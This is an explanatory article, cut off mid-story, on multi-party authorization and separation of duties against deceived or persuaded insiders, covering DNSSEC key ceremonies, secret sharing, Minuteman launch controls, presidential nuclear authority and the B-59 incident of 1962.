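# Multi-party authorization and separation of duties against manipulated insiders

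## What is multi-party authorization, and what is it meant to stop?

Multi-party authorization is a rule that an action takes effect only after two or more authorized people approve it. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to large transfers, and software companies to changes in critical code. More recently, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI laboratories use it for critical operations on the most capable models. In each case, the rule is meant to stop an insider, a person with legitimate access, from doing serious harm alone. The person may intend harm, or may be a manipulated insider, whom someone else has deceived, pressured or persuaded into serving an aim that is not their own.

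Paychecks are an everyday example. A payroll clerk prepares a paycheck by entering the name, hours and amount, and a manager authorizes it, confirming that the employee exists and did the work. The clerk can't pay an invented employee, and the manager can't pay a friend, without the other's involvement. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same example. The principle, as given in its entry for separation of duties (*SoD*), is that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone.

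### The terms and how they differ

The paycheck illustrates separation of duties, which means splitting a task into steps held by different people so that nobody can complete and conceal it alone. Someone who both pays the bills and keeps the books can steal and then alter the record to hide it. For this reason, OWASP's *Separation of duties*, a short guide from a software security group, separates the people who approve an action, carry it out and monitor it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* notes that a second operator also forces a thief to find an accomplice and will often catch the first operator's honest mistakes.

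The two-person rule, or dual control, is the simplest form of multi-party authorization and requires two people to act together. NIST classes it as a kind of separation of duties. Any authorized user can start the operation and any other authorized user can finish it, whereas payroll fixes the roles in advance and a clerk may never act as manager. The two people may have the same job, training and information, which makes the rule easy to staff but also means the second person may not know anything the first doesn't.

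NIST defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand. Its definition of *dual authorization* also includes this ability to detect. A colleague who signs without understanding what is on the screen meets neither definition, although the software will usually accept the signature.

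Split knowledge divides a secret rather than a task. Each person holds part of a password or cryptographic key, and no part is useful without the others. A k-of-n quorum requires approval from k of n eligible approvers. The two are often combined, and NIST's *split knowledge* entry includes a version in which any k shares can rebuild a key, while k – 1 shares reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. But a quorum can also consist of votes or signatures, with no secret involved.

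Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) uses all of these together to protect the root key of the domain name system, the internet's directory. Engineers added digital signatures to the directory so that software could detect forged entries, and the chain of signatures begins with this single key. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices in guarded buildings. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) lists who must be present to use it. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together, which is the two-person rule. Two safe controllers then give access to the devices and the credentials that activate them. Switching on a device takes three of seven "crypto officers", each with a physical key to a safe deposit box. In total, at least seven people in four roles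 must take part. The rules also separate duties by barring anyone from holding more than one trusted role and barring auditors from taking part in controlling the key.

The crypto officers bring the key that opens a box, and enough of them must stay for as long as the device is active. Their value does not depend on a memorized secret, because PTI's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints the PIN for every officer's smartcard, 11223344. The officers also watch the ceremony. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a description of these posts, they give feedback during the ceremony and attest to the wider internet community about how it went. PTI chooses them from separate organizations with no ties to itself, to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

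PTI uses split knowledge to protect backup copies of the root key. It encrypts them under another key and divides that key among seven outside share holders, any five of whom can rebuild it. No person or organization may ever hold the whole key. Unlike a crypto officer, a share holder could in principle contribute without learning what anyone meant to do with the key. The five-of-seven threshold is harder to abuse than the three-of-seven threshold for crypto officers, but easier to block. Losing three shares would prevent recovery, whereas signing would stop only if five officers were missing.

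The cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out the arithmetic for this kind of sharing in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every possible group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir used a curve instead. For a quorum of two, the curve is a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, so its holder learns nothing about which is correct. (For this to be exactly true, Shamir uses modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.) A quorum of three uses a parabola, and larger quorums use curves of higher degree.

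In Shamir's example, any three executives can sign a company check, so a dishonest one needs two accomplices. He also showed how to weight the shares, so that a president who holds three can sign alone. The rule still requires three shares, but one person can meet it, so anyone assessing such a rule should count the people needed to sign rather than the shares.

### Early statements in computer security

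Computer scientists borrowed the idea from vaults and weapons. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "separation of privilege", holds that a protection mechanism should require two keys where feasible. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973, and cited bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. They reasoned that different people, programs or organizations could hold the two keys, so that no single accident, deception or betrayal would be enough to expose what the lock protects. This argument assumes that each deception reaches only one key holder, so it fails if the same lie deceives both.

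In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought separation of duty from bookkeeping into computer security. They argued that military computer security was mostly about stopping people from reading secrets, while businesses worried more about integrity, meaning that nobody, including authorized staff, should be able to corrupt the records. In the Clark-Wilson model, users may change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, which Clark and Wilson called well-formed transactions. No program can check from the inside whether the records match the real world, so the model uses separation of duty for that.

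Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase, in which one person authorizes the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorizes payment. Anyone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never came. The strength of this arrangement comes less from the number of people than from what each of them sees. The person at the loading dock can see whether there is a crate without relying on paperwork from the purchasing office. Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion (a knowing agreement between insiders to defeat the check) would get around it, and suggested choosing people at random for some operations so that conspirators could not count on being picked together. Computing and auditing specialists held a three-day meeting about the paper that October, which is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop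 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Current US government guidance still includes the caveat about collusion. *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, as published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes separation of duties as a way to reduce malevolent activity "without collusion". The companion control, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to guard against collusion, and to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response. Many institutions therefore keep an emergency override, which lets people act without the usual approvals when time is short. An attacker may find it easier to create an emergency than to win over a second approver.

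### Authority and ability

A multi-party authorization rule can divide authority, which is the legal or institutional right to order an act, or ability, which is the physical or technical means of carrying it out. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) draws this distinction for nuclear weapons. In most if not all nuclear-armed countries, the authority to use the weapons sits much higher in the chain of command than the ability to use them, and several countries give that authority to one political leader. The two-person rule lower in the chain divides the ability, which makes unauthorized use less likely but offers little protection against a terrible order from the person authorized to give it.

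The people who share the ability to launch might still balk at an order. Lewis and Tertrais mention at least one American submarine captain who indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime. They give this little weight, because military discipline means crews would follow the order in the vast majority of cases, and in a crisis they might follow even an irrational one.

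Dividing authority means that more than one person must agree that an act should happen. A board that can sell a company only by majority vote works this way, and so does NATO, where collective use of nuclear weapons needs the consensus of all members of the North Atlantic Council. A duty to consult others is not multi-party authorization. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that Congress could require a US president, when time permits, to confer with the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. That might well improve the decision, but none of the three would have a veto, so the president could proceed even if they all objected.

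Dividing the ability to act between two technicians may be enough if an outsider has deceived one of them, since the other can refuse to turn a key without a valid order. But if the outsider has deceived the executive who issues valid orders, both technicians will receive a valid order and see no reason to refuse it.

### Four kinds of insider

How much a second approver can help depends on what is wrong with the first person's request and whether the approver could notice the problem.

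A malicious insider knows that the act is wrong and hides it, so the request doesn't match the facts. For example, it may name an employee nobody has met, or describe a code change as doing less than it does. To catch the mismatch, the approver has to check the substance of the act closely, because the insider's manner probably won't reveal it. If the approver does check, the insider has to recruit an accomplice, and any colleague the insider approaches might report it to security.

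A coerced insider also knows that the act is wrong, but is responding to a threat against themselves or their family. The request may contain the same gap. The insider may also show distress, haste or an unexplained break with routine, and may want the approver to notice. An approver in the same room has a fair chance of noticing, but one who gets a notification on a phone sees only the request and has to spot the problem from its contents. The rule provides some protection before anyone notices a problem, because threatening one employee is no longer enough to ensure that the act is carried out.

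A deceived insider shows no warning signs because they sincerely believe something false, perhaps that a forged invoice is real or that the voice on the telephone belongs to the chief executive. The approver therefore has to check the claim against a source the deceiver did not supply, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract rather than the one printed on the invoice. Reading the same forged invoice and asking the deceived colleague whether it is genuine will not expose the fraud, because the colleague will say yes in good faith.

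The sincerely persuaded insider is the hardest to stop. This person may have most of the facts right but has come to believe that an act the institution would forbid is justified. An engineer might conclude that releasing a confidential file is a moral duty, or that a safety check does more harm than good and should be removed tonight. There may be no forged document or nervousness for the approver to notice. The approver has to find the flaw in what may be a good argument, or recognize that the two of them aren't authorized to decide the matter, however strong the case. The approver then has to maintain that position against a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

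Persuaded insiders also differ from malicious ones in that they have no reason to avoid the other approver. They will explain their reasons openly, and if those reasons worked on one employee, they may work on the next. This matters for anything that relies on the idea of "collusion", because two people can approve a harmful act together without either knowingly agreeing to defeat a check. Real cases do not always fit one category, since persuasion often includes some false facts, and a person who was deceived at first may stay committed after learning the truth.

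### The assumption underneath

Multi-party authorization rests on the assumption that approvers seldom fail together. A second approver helps because, when the first fails, the second will probably be honest, uncoerced, well informed and clear-headed. The rule can work even with quite unreliable approvers, as long as they fail at different times and for different reasons, but it does not work when the same failure affects all of them.

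Few institutions write this down, but PTI does. It chose its combinations of role holders so that, if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collaborate is below one in a million. PTI calls this a binomial probability, which assumes that one officer being corrupt makes the next no more or less likely to be. To make that plausible, PTI uses officers from unconnected organizations, gives each person only one role and repeats background checks. The assumption looks reasonable for bribery and theft, although the 5% is a planning figure and not a measurement.

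It fits people who have been deceived or persuaded much less well. Dishonesty is at least partly a trait people bring with them, which an institution can screen for, but whether someone falls for a false message also depends on the message and on who else receives it. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but approvers in most organizations are colleagues who read the same briefings, trust the same experts and ask each other for advice. A campaign that reaches one of them through any of those channels can reach the others too.

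## How do nuclear forces keep one person from using a weapon?

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Pairs of Air Force officers control them from capsules about 60 feet below ground, working 24-hour shifts (Stars and Stripes, 2025). To launch a missile, at least four officers in two capsules must act together, using a code that none of them should have until an order arrives.

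### A Minuteman launch, step by step

To order a launch, the US president proves his identity to a command center, normally the Pentagon's, with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers there turn his decision into an Emergency Action Message for the launch crews. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history and critique of US launch authority, the message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles.

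The two officers in each capsule then check the message. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare the code inside it with the code they have received, which protects against an outsider who broadcasts a convincing order. In the older procedure, if the codes didn't match, the crew had to ask for a new transmission and could not turn the launch keys. The keys were kept in the same safe, and each officer had a separate lock on it to protect against the other taking them alone, for example while his partner slept.

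A match tells the crew only that the sender had access to the codes in the message. Blair (2018) points out in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that crews who find a match assume the order came from the president, although the Pentagon war room and its backup centers also hold all of those codes.

Next, the crew enters the strike plan and the unlock codes, which "enables" the missiles. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes a code specialist who compares this step to cocking a pistol. Because the codes arrive with the order, two officers who decided to start a war on their own would have the keys but could not enable the missiles.

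The officers then turn their keys at the same moment. At Delta One, a retired capsule described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Crews today turn a key and three other switches together, which takes both hands of both officers, so an officer who overpowered a colleague still could not turn them all.

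When the two officers in a capsule turn their keys, they send one "launch vote", and a missile needs votes from two separate crews to launch. This guards against the two officers attempting an unauthorized launch together, perhaps because one has persuaded the other during a long shift.

Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-officer crews in separate capsules, and a launch requires a quorum of two crews, with both officers in each agreeing. This rule also makes a valid order hard to block. Four officers could do so by refusing, but only if each sat in a different capsule. As Knight-Boyle notes, the missiles would still launch if all six officers in three of the crews refused. The Air Force can also set the missiles to accept a radio command from an airborne command post in case every underground crew is compromised.

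### Two-person crews and coded locks

In the first years after 1945, the United States kept its armed forces from using nuclear weapons on their own mainly by leaving the bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This separated duties between institutions, since a nuclear strike required both the commission's bombs and the military's aircraft. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, President Truman never transferred more than nine complete weapons to the military. This arrangement broke down as weapon designs changed and commanders needed to respond faster to a Soviet attack. When President Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons.

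Because the military held complete weapons, the check had to operate within the units that handled them. The two-person concept, which took hold in the 1950s and 1960s, covers maintenance and handling as well as launch. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the Air Force's aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or critical component. Engineers built the same idea into the Minuteman missile, which entered service in the early 1960s.

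A second person adds little protection without a practical way to stop the first. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter on security engineering by Anderson, reproduces a report to President Kennedy from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, about American bombs on allied runways. At a German airfield, a German pilot sat in a plane loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

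In 1962 Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American weapons then with NATO commands. His officials presented this to Congress as protection against foreigners, but Anderson writes that unauthorized use by American officers topped Wiesner's list of dangers. A local commander under attack might sincerely believe that Washington would approve if it knew how bad things were, and a deputy who had lived through the same battle might well agree.

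The permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon, prevents the people guarding a warhead from detonating it without a code from higher command. Early versions used four digits and later ones used up to twelve, with separate codes to enable and authorize the weapon. Other mechanisms can wreck a stolen warhead before a thief gets it to work. Unlike a two-person rule, the lock can hold even if everyone on the base agrees to use the weapon, because the code is kept elsewhere.

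Coded locks depend on people installing them and keeping the codes secret. Twenty years after development of the locks began, about half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit ones. Blair has claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, left the Minuteman authorization codes at 00000000 until 1977. Anderson reports this but notes that others say the zeros applied only to a different code. The Navy did not finish fitting coded controls to its submar ­ine missiles until 1997, and before then a crew that had lost contact with Washington could technically have launched.

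### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. These goals can conflict, because a lock that prevents unauthorized use may also stop a weapon from working when the president needs it. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, and Lewis and Tertrais use it to compare nuclear-armed states.

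The Minuteman voting system stops a single rogue crew from launching, and it also lets the other crews override one that tries to block a valid order. The Air Force vets missile crews to remove people who might refuse to turn their keys as well as people who might turn them without orders. If preventing unauthorized launches were the only goal, the Air Force could require votes from all five crews. It requires two because it also has to plan for crews that are dead, cut off or unwilling.

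Early Cold War presidents went much further toward "always" by giving commanders authority in advance. Instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1959 let certain commanders use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson changed these orders after every adviser at an October 1968 meeting urged him to. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal advance authority appears to have ended in 1992.

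Better warning and communications made it easier to return control to the president, but the fear of "decapitation", an attack that kills the president and his successors before they can order a response, remains. Edelman (2026) argues in *The Three-Body Problem* that new Chinese and Russian weapons have revived this prospect. This is a serious problem for proposals to require more consent at the top, because each required approver is another person an enemy could kill or cut off to prevent retaliation.

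### The president acts alone

None of the checks on missile crews applies to the president, who gives the order. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to use nuclear weapons, and that neither can overrule him. Blair says the secretary of defense has no role beyond giving advice if asked, although many people believe the secretary must confirm the order.

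Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman insisted that nobody use another bomb without his express authority, and the National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948. "The President and the Bomb" attributes the policy to Truman's fear that generals would be too willing to use the weapons. Presidential control also replaced a rule that required two parties to agree. Under the 1943 Quebec Agreement, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb against another country, but a new agreement with Britain canceled the old one in 1948.

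Knight-Boyle asked Robert Kehler whether anyone would stop a president who ordered an attack for no apparent reason. Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, said he would ask whether vital national interests were at stake and say he needed more information. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and he found it implausible that they would simply go along with one. But Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more worried about a president acting erratically during a war, when a strike would be easier to justify legally.

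Any resistance would also have to come early. Once the command center sends the message, officers in the capsules have almost no information about why the president wants a strike. Blair expects that an attempt by Strategic Command to cancel the order would almost certainly come too late. According to *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, there are checks to verify that officers carry out a presidential order properly, but few to establish that there is a good reason for it.

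The president may also be sane and sincere but wrong about whether an attack is under way. US warning centers try to prevent this by comparing two independent kinds of evidence. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars can pick up the missile about ten minutes later. Because the two systems rely on different physical principles, a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false alarm in the other.

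A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take 15. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and Blair says that in some scenarios the president might get a 30-second briefing and six minutes to deliberate. The president could therefore order a launch before radars had confirmed the attack, and if the alarm was false, the crews would still receive an authentic order.

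### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he recalls assuming that some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and later discharged him. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), whose author tracked Hering down, concludes that his question has no good answer. The conversation took place in private after class, so its details depend on Hering's memory, but his point holds because a matching code does not show whether the president is sane.

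In 1974, as the Watergate scandal brought down President Nixon, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. The evidence for this is mixed. The Washington Post reported in August 1974 on precautions against orders that bypassed the normal chain of command, but Pearls and Irritations notes a historian's suspicion that Schlesinger leaked the story. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes Schlesinger recalling a July 1974 meeting with General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about orders. Axios' *First look* (2022) describes a book in which an anonymous officer remembers a blunt message to check before any launch.

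However, History News Network says that no documents or public officials support the story and that some contradict it. The Nixon Foundation's *Let's look at the record* also denies that there is any evidence, though the foundation has an interest in Nixon's reputation. Schlesinger probably spoke to Brown about irregular orders. The instruction about nuclear weapons is less certain, because the evidence for it comes largely from Schlesinger and an unnamed officer.

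The 2021 case is better documented. In the last days of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senior officers to include him if they received a launch order. The Japan Times (2021) reports this from a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who write that he asked each officer to agree aloud and considered the answer an oath. Milley later defended his review of launch procedures to Congress. In a September 2021 memorandum, he wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that the chairman would join a conference to authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed. There is little doubt that he spoke to the officers, but it is disputed whether he was reminding them of existing procedure or adding a check of his own.

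If Schlesinger and Milley did mean to create a second approval, they had no authority to do so. Officers would not have had to wait for them, and a president could have bypassed them. Blair thinks Schlesinger's intervention may have been prudent, but calls this kind of back channel an unreliable stopgap that sets a bad precedent.

### Should a second official have to agree?

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both scholars, made the best-known proposal for a formal check. Before a nuclear first strike, the secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply if the United States were under attack. Blair considers this one of the stronger ideas, partly because it would help against hackers who forged a presidential command. In 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to require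 certification by the defense secretary, and reintroduced another to require congressional approval for a first strike.

Critics see legal and practical problems. Knight-Boyle argues that giving unelected officials a veto over the commander in chief is constitutionally and democratically questionable. Officials might also disagree about what counts as being under attack, or be dead or unreachable when the president needed them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (2019) accepts that the president's power lacks strong checks, but warns that limiting it raises serious constitutional and strategic issues. Participants in a CSIS discussion worried that shared control could delay a response and make US promises to retaliate less believable.

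Much of this argument applies to shared control over retaliation, which Betts and Waxman leave to the president. It has less force against a check on a first strike that the president has considered for days. Lewis and Tertrais also found no evidence that adversaries regard threats as less credible when they come from countries with collective decision-making. The constitutional question remains open, as does the question of how to draw a clear line between first use and an imminent attack.

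Choosing the second official may be harder. Knight-Boyle doubts that a presidential appointee would provide much of a check. The attorney general would at least be answering a different question, but the defense secretary would probably hear the same briefing as the president, from the same people, in the same few minutes. The secretary might stop a drunk or irrational president, but could easily share the president's mistake about a false warning.

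A duty to consult, the weaker alternative, would largely write existing practice into law. In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how presidents have dealt with their sole authority to use nuclear weapons, Kos found that they consulted their advisers but did not always follow the advice. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she regards this as an argument for eliminating them.

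### Other nuclear-armed states

Almost all nuclear-armed states claim to require two people somewhere in the process, according to Lewis and Tertrais. North Korea is the exception, mainly because so little information is available. Two people may each hold half of a code, a separate official may have to witness an order, or one chain of command may control the missiles while another controls the warheads. According to the popular account, three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had to agree before firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

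Countries vary more in who makes the decision. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel tend to expect a collective decision, even where the prime minister has the legal authority to act alone. France and Russia are closer to the American model. China's process was thought to be more collective, but that may have changed under Xi Jinping.

Britain has also prepared differently for decapitation, an attack that destroys the government. Anderson describes submarines that carry the material needed to arm their missiles in safes the officers control, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the missiles. After such an attack, the officers can launch by agreement among themselves. This makes retaliation more certain than if a code were held only in London, but it also makes the officers' agreement the last barrier to a launch.

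### AI in warning and command

US policy is to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024, and the Trump administration restated the US commitment in October 2025. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes the administration's statement that a human will remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress has enacted the same language.

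This does not rule out AI in the systems that support the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of a command network that may include 250 separate systems. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 agreement, says in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most of the upgrades replace analog equipment with digital and don't necessarily involve AI. The likely exceptions are planning, combining intelligence data, and early warning. She considers inaccurate information the main danger, and notes that good data for training an early-warning model is hard to get. Deepfakes in the news could also mislead leaders during a crisis.

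A human can take part in the decision to launch and still depend on a machine for nearly everything he knows about an attack. Today, a radar operator and a satellite operator can check each other because their instruments work differently. If the same AI model interpreted both sets of data, a single error could make a false attack appear in both. The president, his advisers and any second official whose consent the law required would then be relying on the same false information.

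## Has a required second person ever stopped a catastrophe?

A required second person may have stopped a catastrophe, but none of the best-known cases clearly proves it. A clear example would need someone who had decided to act, a rule requiring another person's consent, a refusal that stopped the act, and good reason to think the act would have been catastrophic. The usual candidate is the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American warships on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

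### The vote on B-59

In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, wanted to fire. The rules required three officers to agree, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be traveling on B-59. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, called this "the most important vote in the history of the Nuclear Age".

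B-59 was one of four diesel submarines sent to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers found it and signaled it to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which make a loud bang. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the Soviet commanders later said they never received it, according to a briefing by the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. B-59's batteries were almost flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting.

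Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that after an especially strong explosion Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or a refusal, and he credits Savitsky with controlling his own temper.

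### What happened on the bridge

The National Security Archive (2022) places the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. Savitsky and Arkhipov went up to the bridge, where low-flying American planes shone searchlights at them and fired cannon past the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the brigade, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky thought the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

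Anatoly Leonenko, head of the submarine's torpedo department, tells much the same story. The Russian naval history *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis") (Komarov, 2022) quotes him at length. In his version, the signalman got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and held up the captain, who always goes down last. Arkhipov noticed an American ship signaling the submarine by lamp and canceled the dive.

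Leonenko also says that earlier, before B-59 surfaced, Savitsky sent him to the stern to prepare the tubes there, which held electric homing torpedoes for self-defense. The lieutenant in charge froze. A petty officer told Leonenko that this meant war, and that they ought to be at home, where their fiancées were waiting. Leonenko swore at them and they got the tubes ready. These men could have delayed the order and seem to have wanted to, but they resisted only briefly.

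### How good is the evidence?

None of the people who describe Savitsky's order saw the exchange on the bridge. Orlov, Leonenko and the navigation officer Viktor Mikhailov were below, and Ketov was on another submarine. Savitsky had died before the 1997 Moscow conference where Arkhipov gave his only known public account.

That account, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), describes the planes, the searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. It does not mention an order to use the nuclear torpedo or anything Arkhipov did to prevent one. He said the lights blinded Savitsky so badly that he physically couldn't give orders, and that by the time he could see again it was clear the plane was firing past them. But he added that the captain might have instinctively ordered a dive, and that once they were underwater nobody would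 have asked where the plane had been aiming.

The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation. That reading is reasonable, because Arkhipov was angry about a newspaper article on the incident and wanted to defend the navy's reputation. But taken literally, his account contradicts Leonenko's, in which Savitsky did give orders.

The witnesses also disagree about timing. Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper that revised its earlier version of the story, draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy. It reports that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all remembered an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo while B-59 was still submerged. But in the passage Komarov quotes, Leonenko's orders at that stage concerned only the stern tubes, and the nuclear torpedo was in the bow. In the Peace News account, Savitsky also reached the control room before the signalman got stuck behind him, which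 would mean the order got further than the Archive believes.

Gary Slaughter, a signaler on the American destroyer *Cony*, recalled using a flashing light to apologize for the plane's behavior. His account suggests there was a message for Arkhipov to notice, although Slaughter could not have known what the Soviet officers were saying to each other.

Other submariners have rejected the story. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) notes that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, but Ketov later said Savitsky had. Nikolai Shumkov, commander of the submarine B-130, insisted that nothing of the kind happened on any of the boats.

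Documents have not settled the matter. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* presents more than 30 files on the crisis that the Russian defense ministry declassified in May 2022. The historian Sergey Radchenko hoped they would shed light on Arkhipov's role but found nothing about it. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), he calls the evidence unconvincing because it is all oral history, but accepts that the lack of a record in the files proves nothing. Komarov doubts that a written record of the order will ever appear. The crew would have destroyed the rough log, and a captain would hardly have let the official one show that he had broken the rules on nuclear weapons.

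Savitsky probably ordered a dive and called for torpedoes, and Arkhipov probably helped stop him. Ketov and Leonenko agree on the odd detail of the blocked stairway, though veterans of the same brigade had decades to compare stories. How close B-59 came to firing is much less certain.

### Did three officers have to agree?

The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for the incident. Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive historian who interviewed Ketov, has said two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. A common explanation is that the captain and the political officer normally both had to consent on Soviet submarines, and that B-59 also required Arkhipov's consent because he was on board. But Orlov, Leonenko and Arkhipov do not describe such a rule in their accounts.

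Accounts differ on who could authorize the use of the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that allowed the use of conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. Shumkov said that only the defense minister could order the use of a nuclear torpedo, and that the political officer's part was to check the decoded message. Under that rule, Savitsky would have needed permission from Moscow, which he couldn't reach. But according to the National Security Archive, captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the submarine, in which case Savitsky may not have needed anyone's permission.

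An incident on Shumkov's submarine supports his version. While destroyers were dropping practice charges on B-130, he ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one. Burr and Blanton recount that the officer responsible for the weapon's security warned that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it. He had wanted to impress the political officer. The security officer's objection cited a rule, but it did not prevent a launch, because Shumkov was bluffing.

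If Leonenko is right, Arkhipov canceled the dive on his own initiative, not because anyone had asked for his consent. He pointed out the signal lamp and interpreted the planes' actions more calmly. He had been under the same searchlights as Savitsky, so he was exposed to whatever had alarmed the captain, but he had a few more seconds to look because the stairway was blocked.

Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, concludes that luck prevented a nuclear war, since Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance. That is largely true of that night, but a navy can require a delay before an irreversible act and ensure that a second officer sees for himself what is happening outside.

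### The Okinawa missile crew

In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a story by Aaron Tovish about a possible near-launch on Okinawa, where the US Air Force kept nuclear cruise missiles. The story relied on the memories of John Bordne, who had served on a launch crew there. Bordne said that in the early hours of October 28, 1962, a routine radio transmission ended with a launch order, and that the codes matched.

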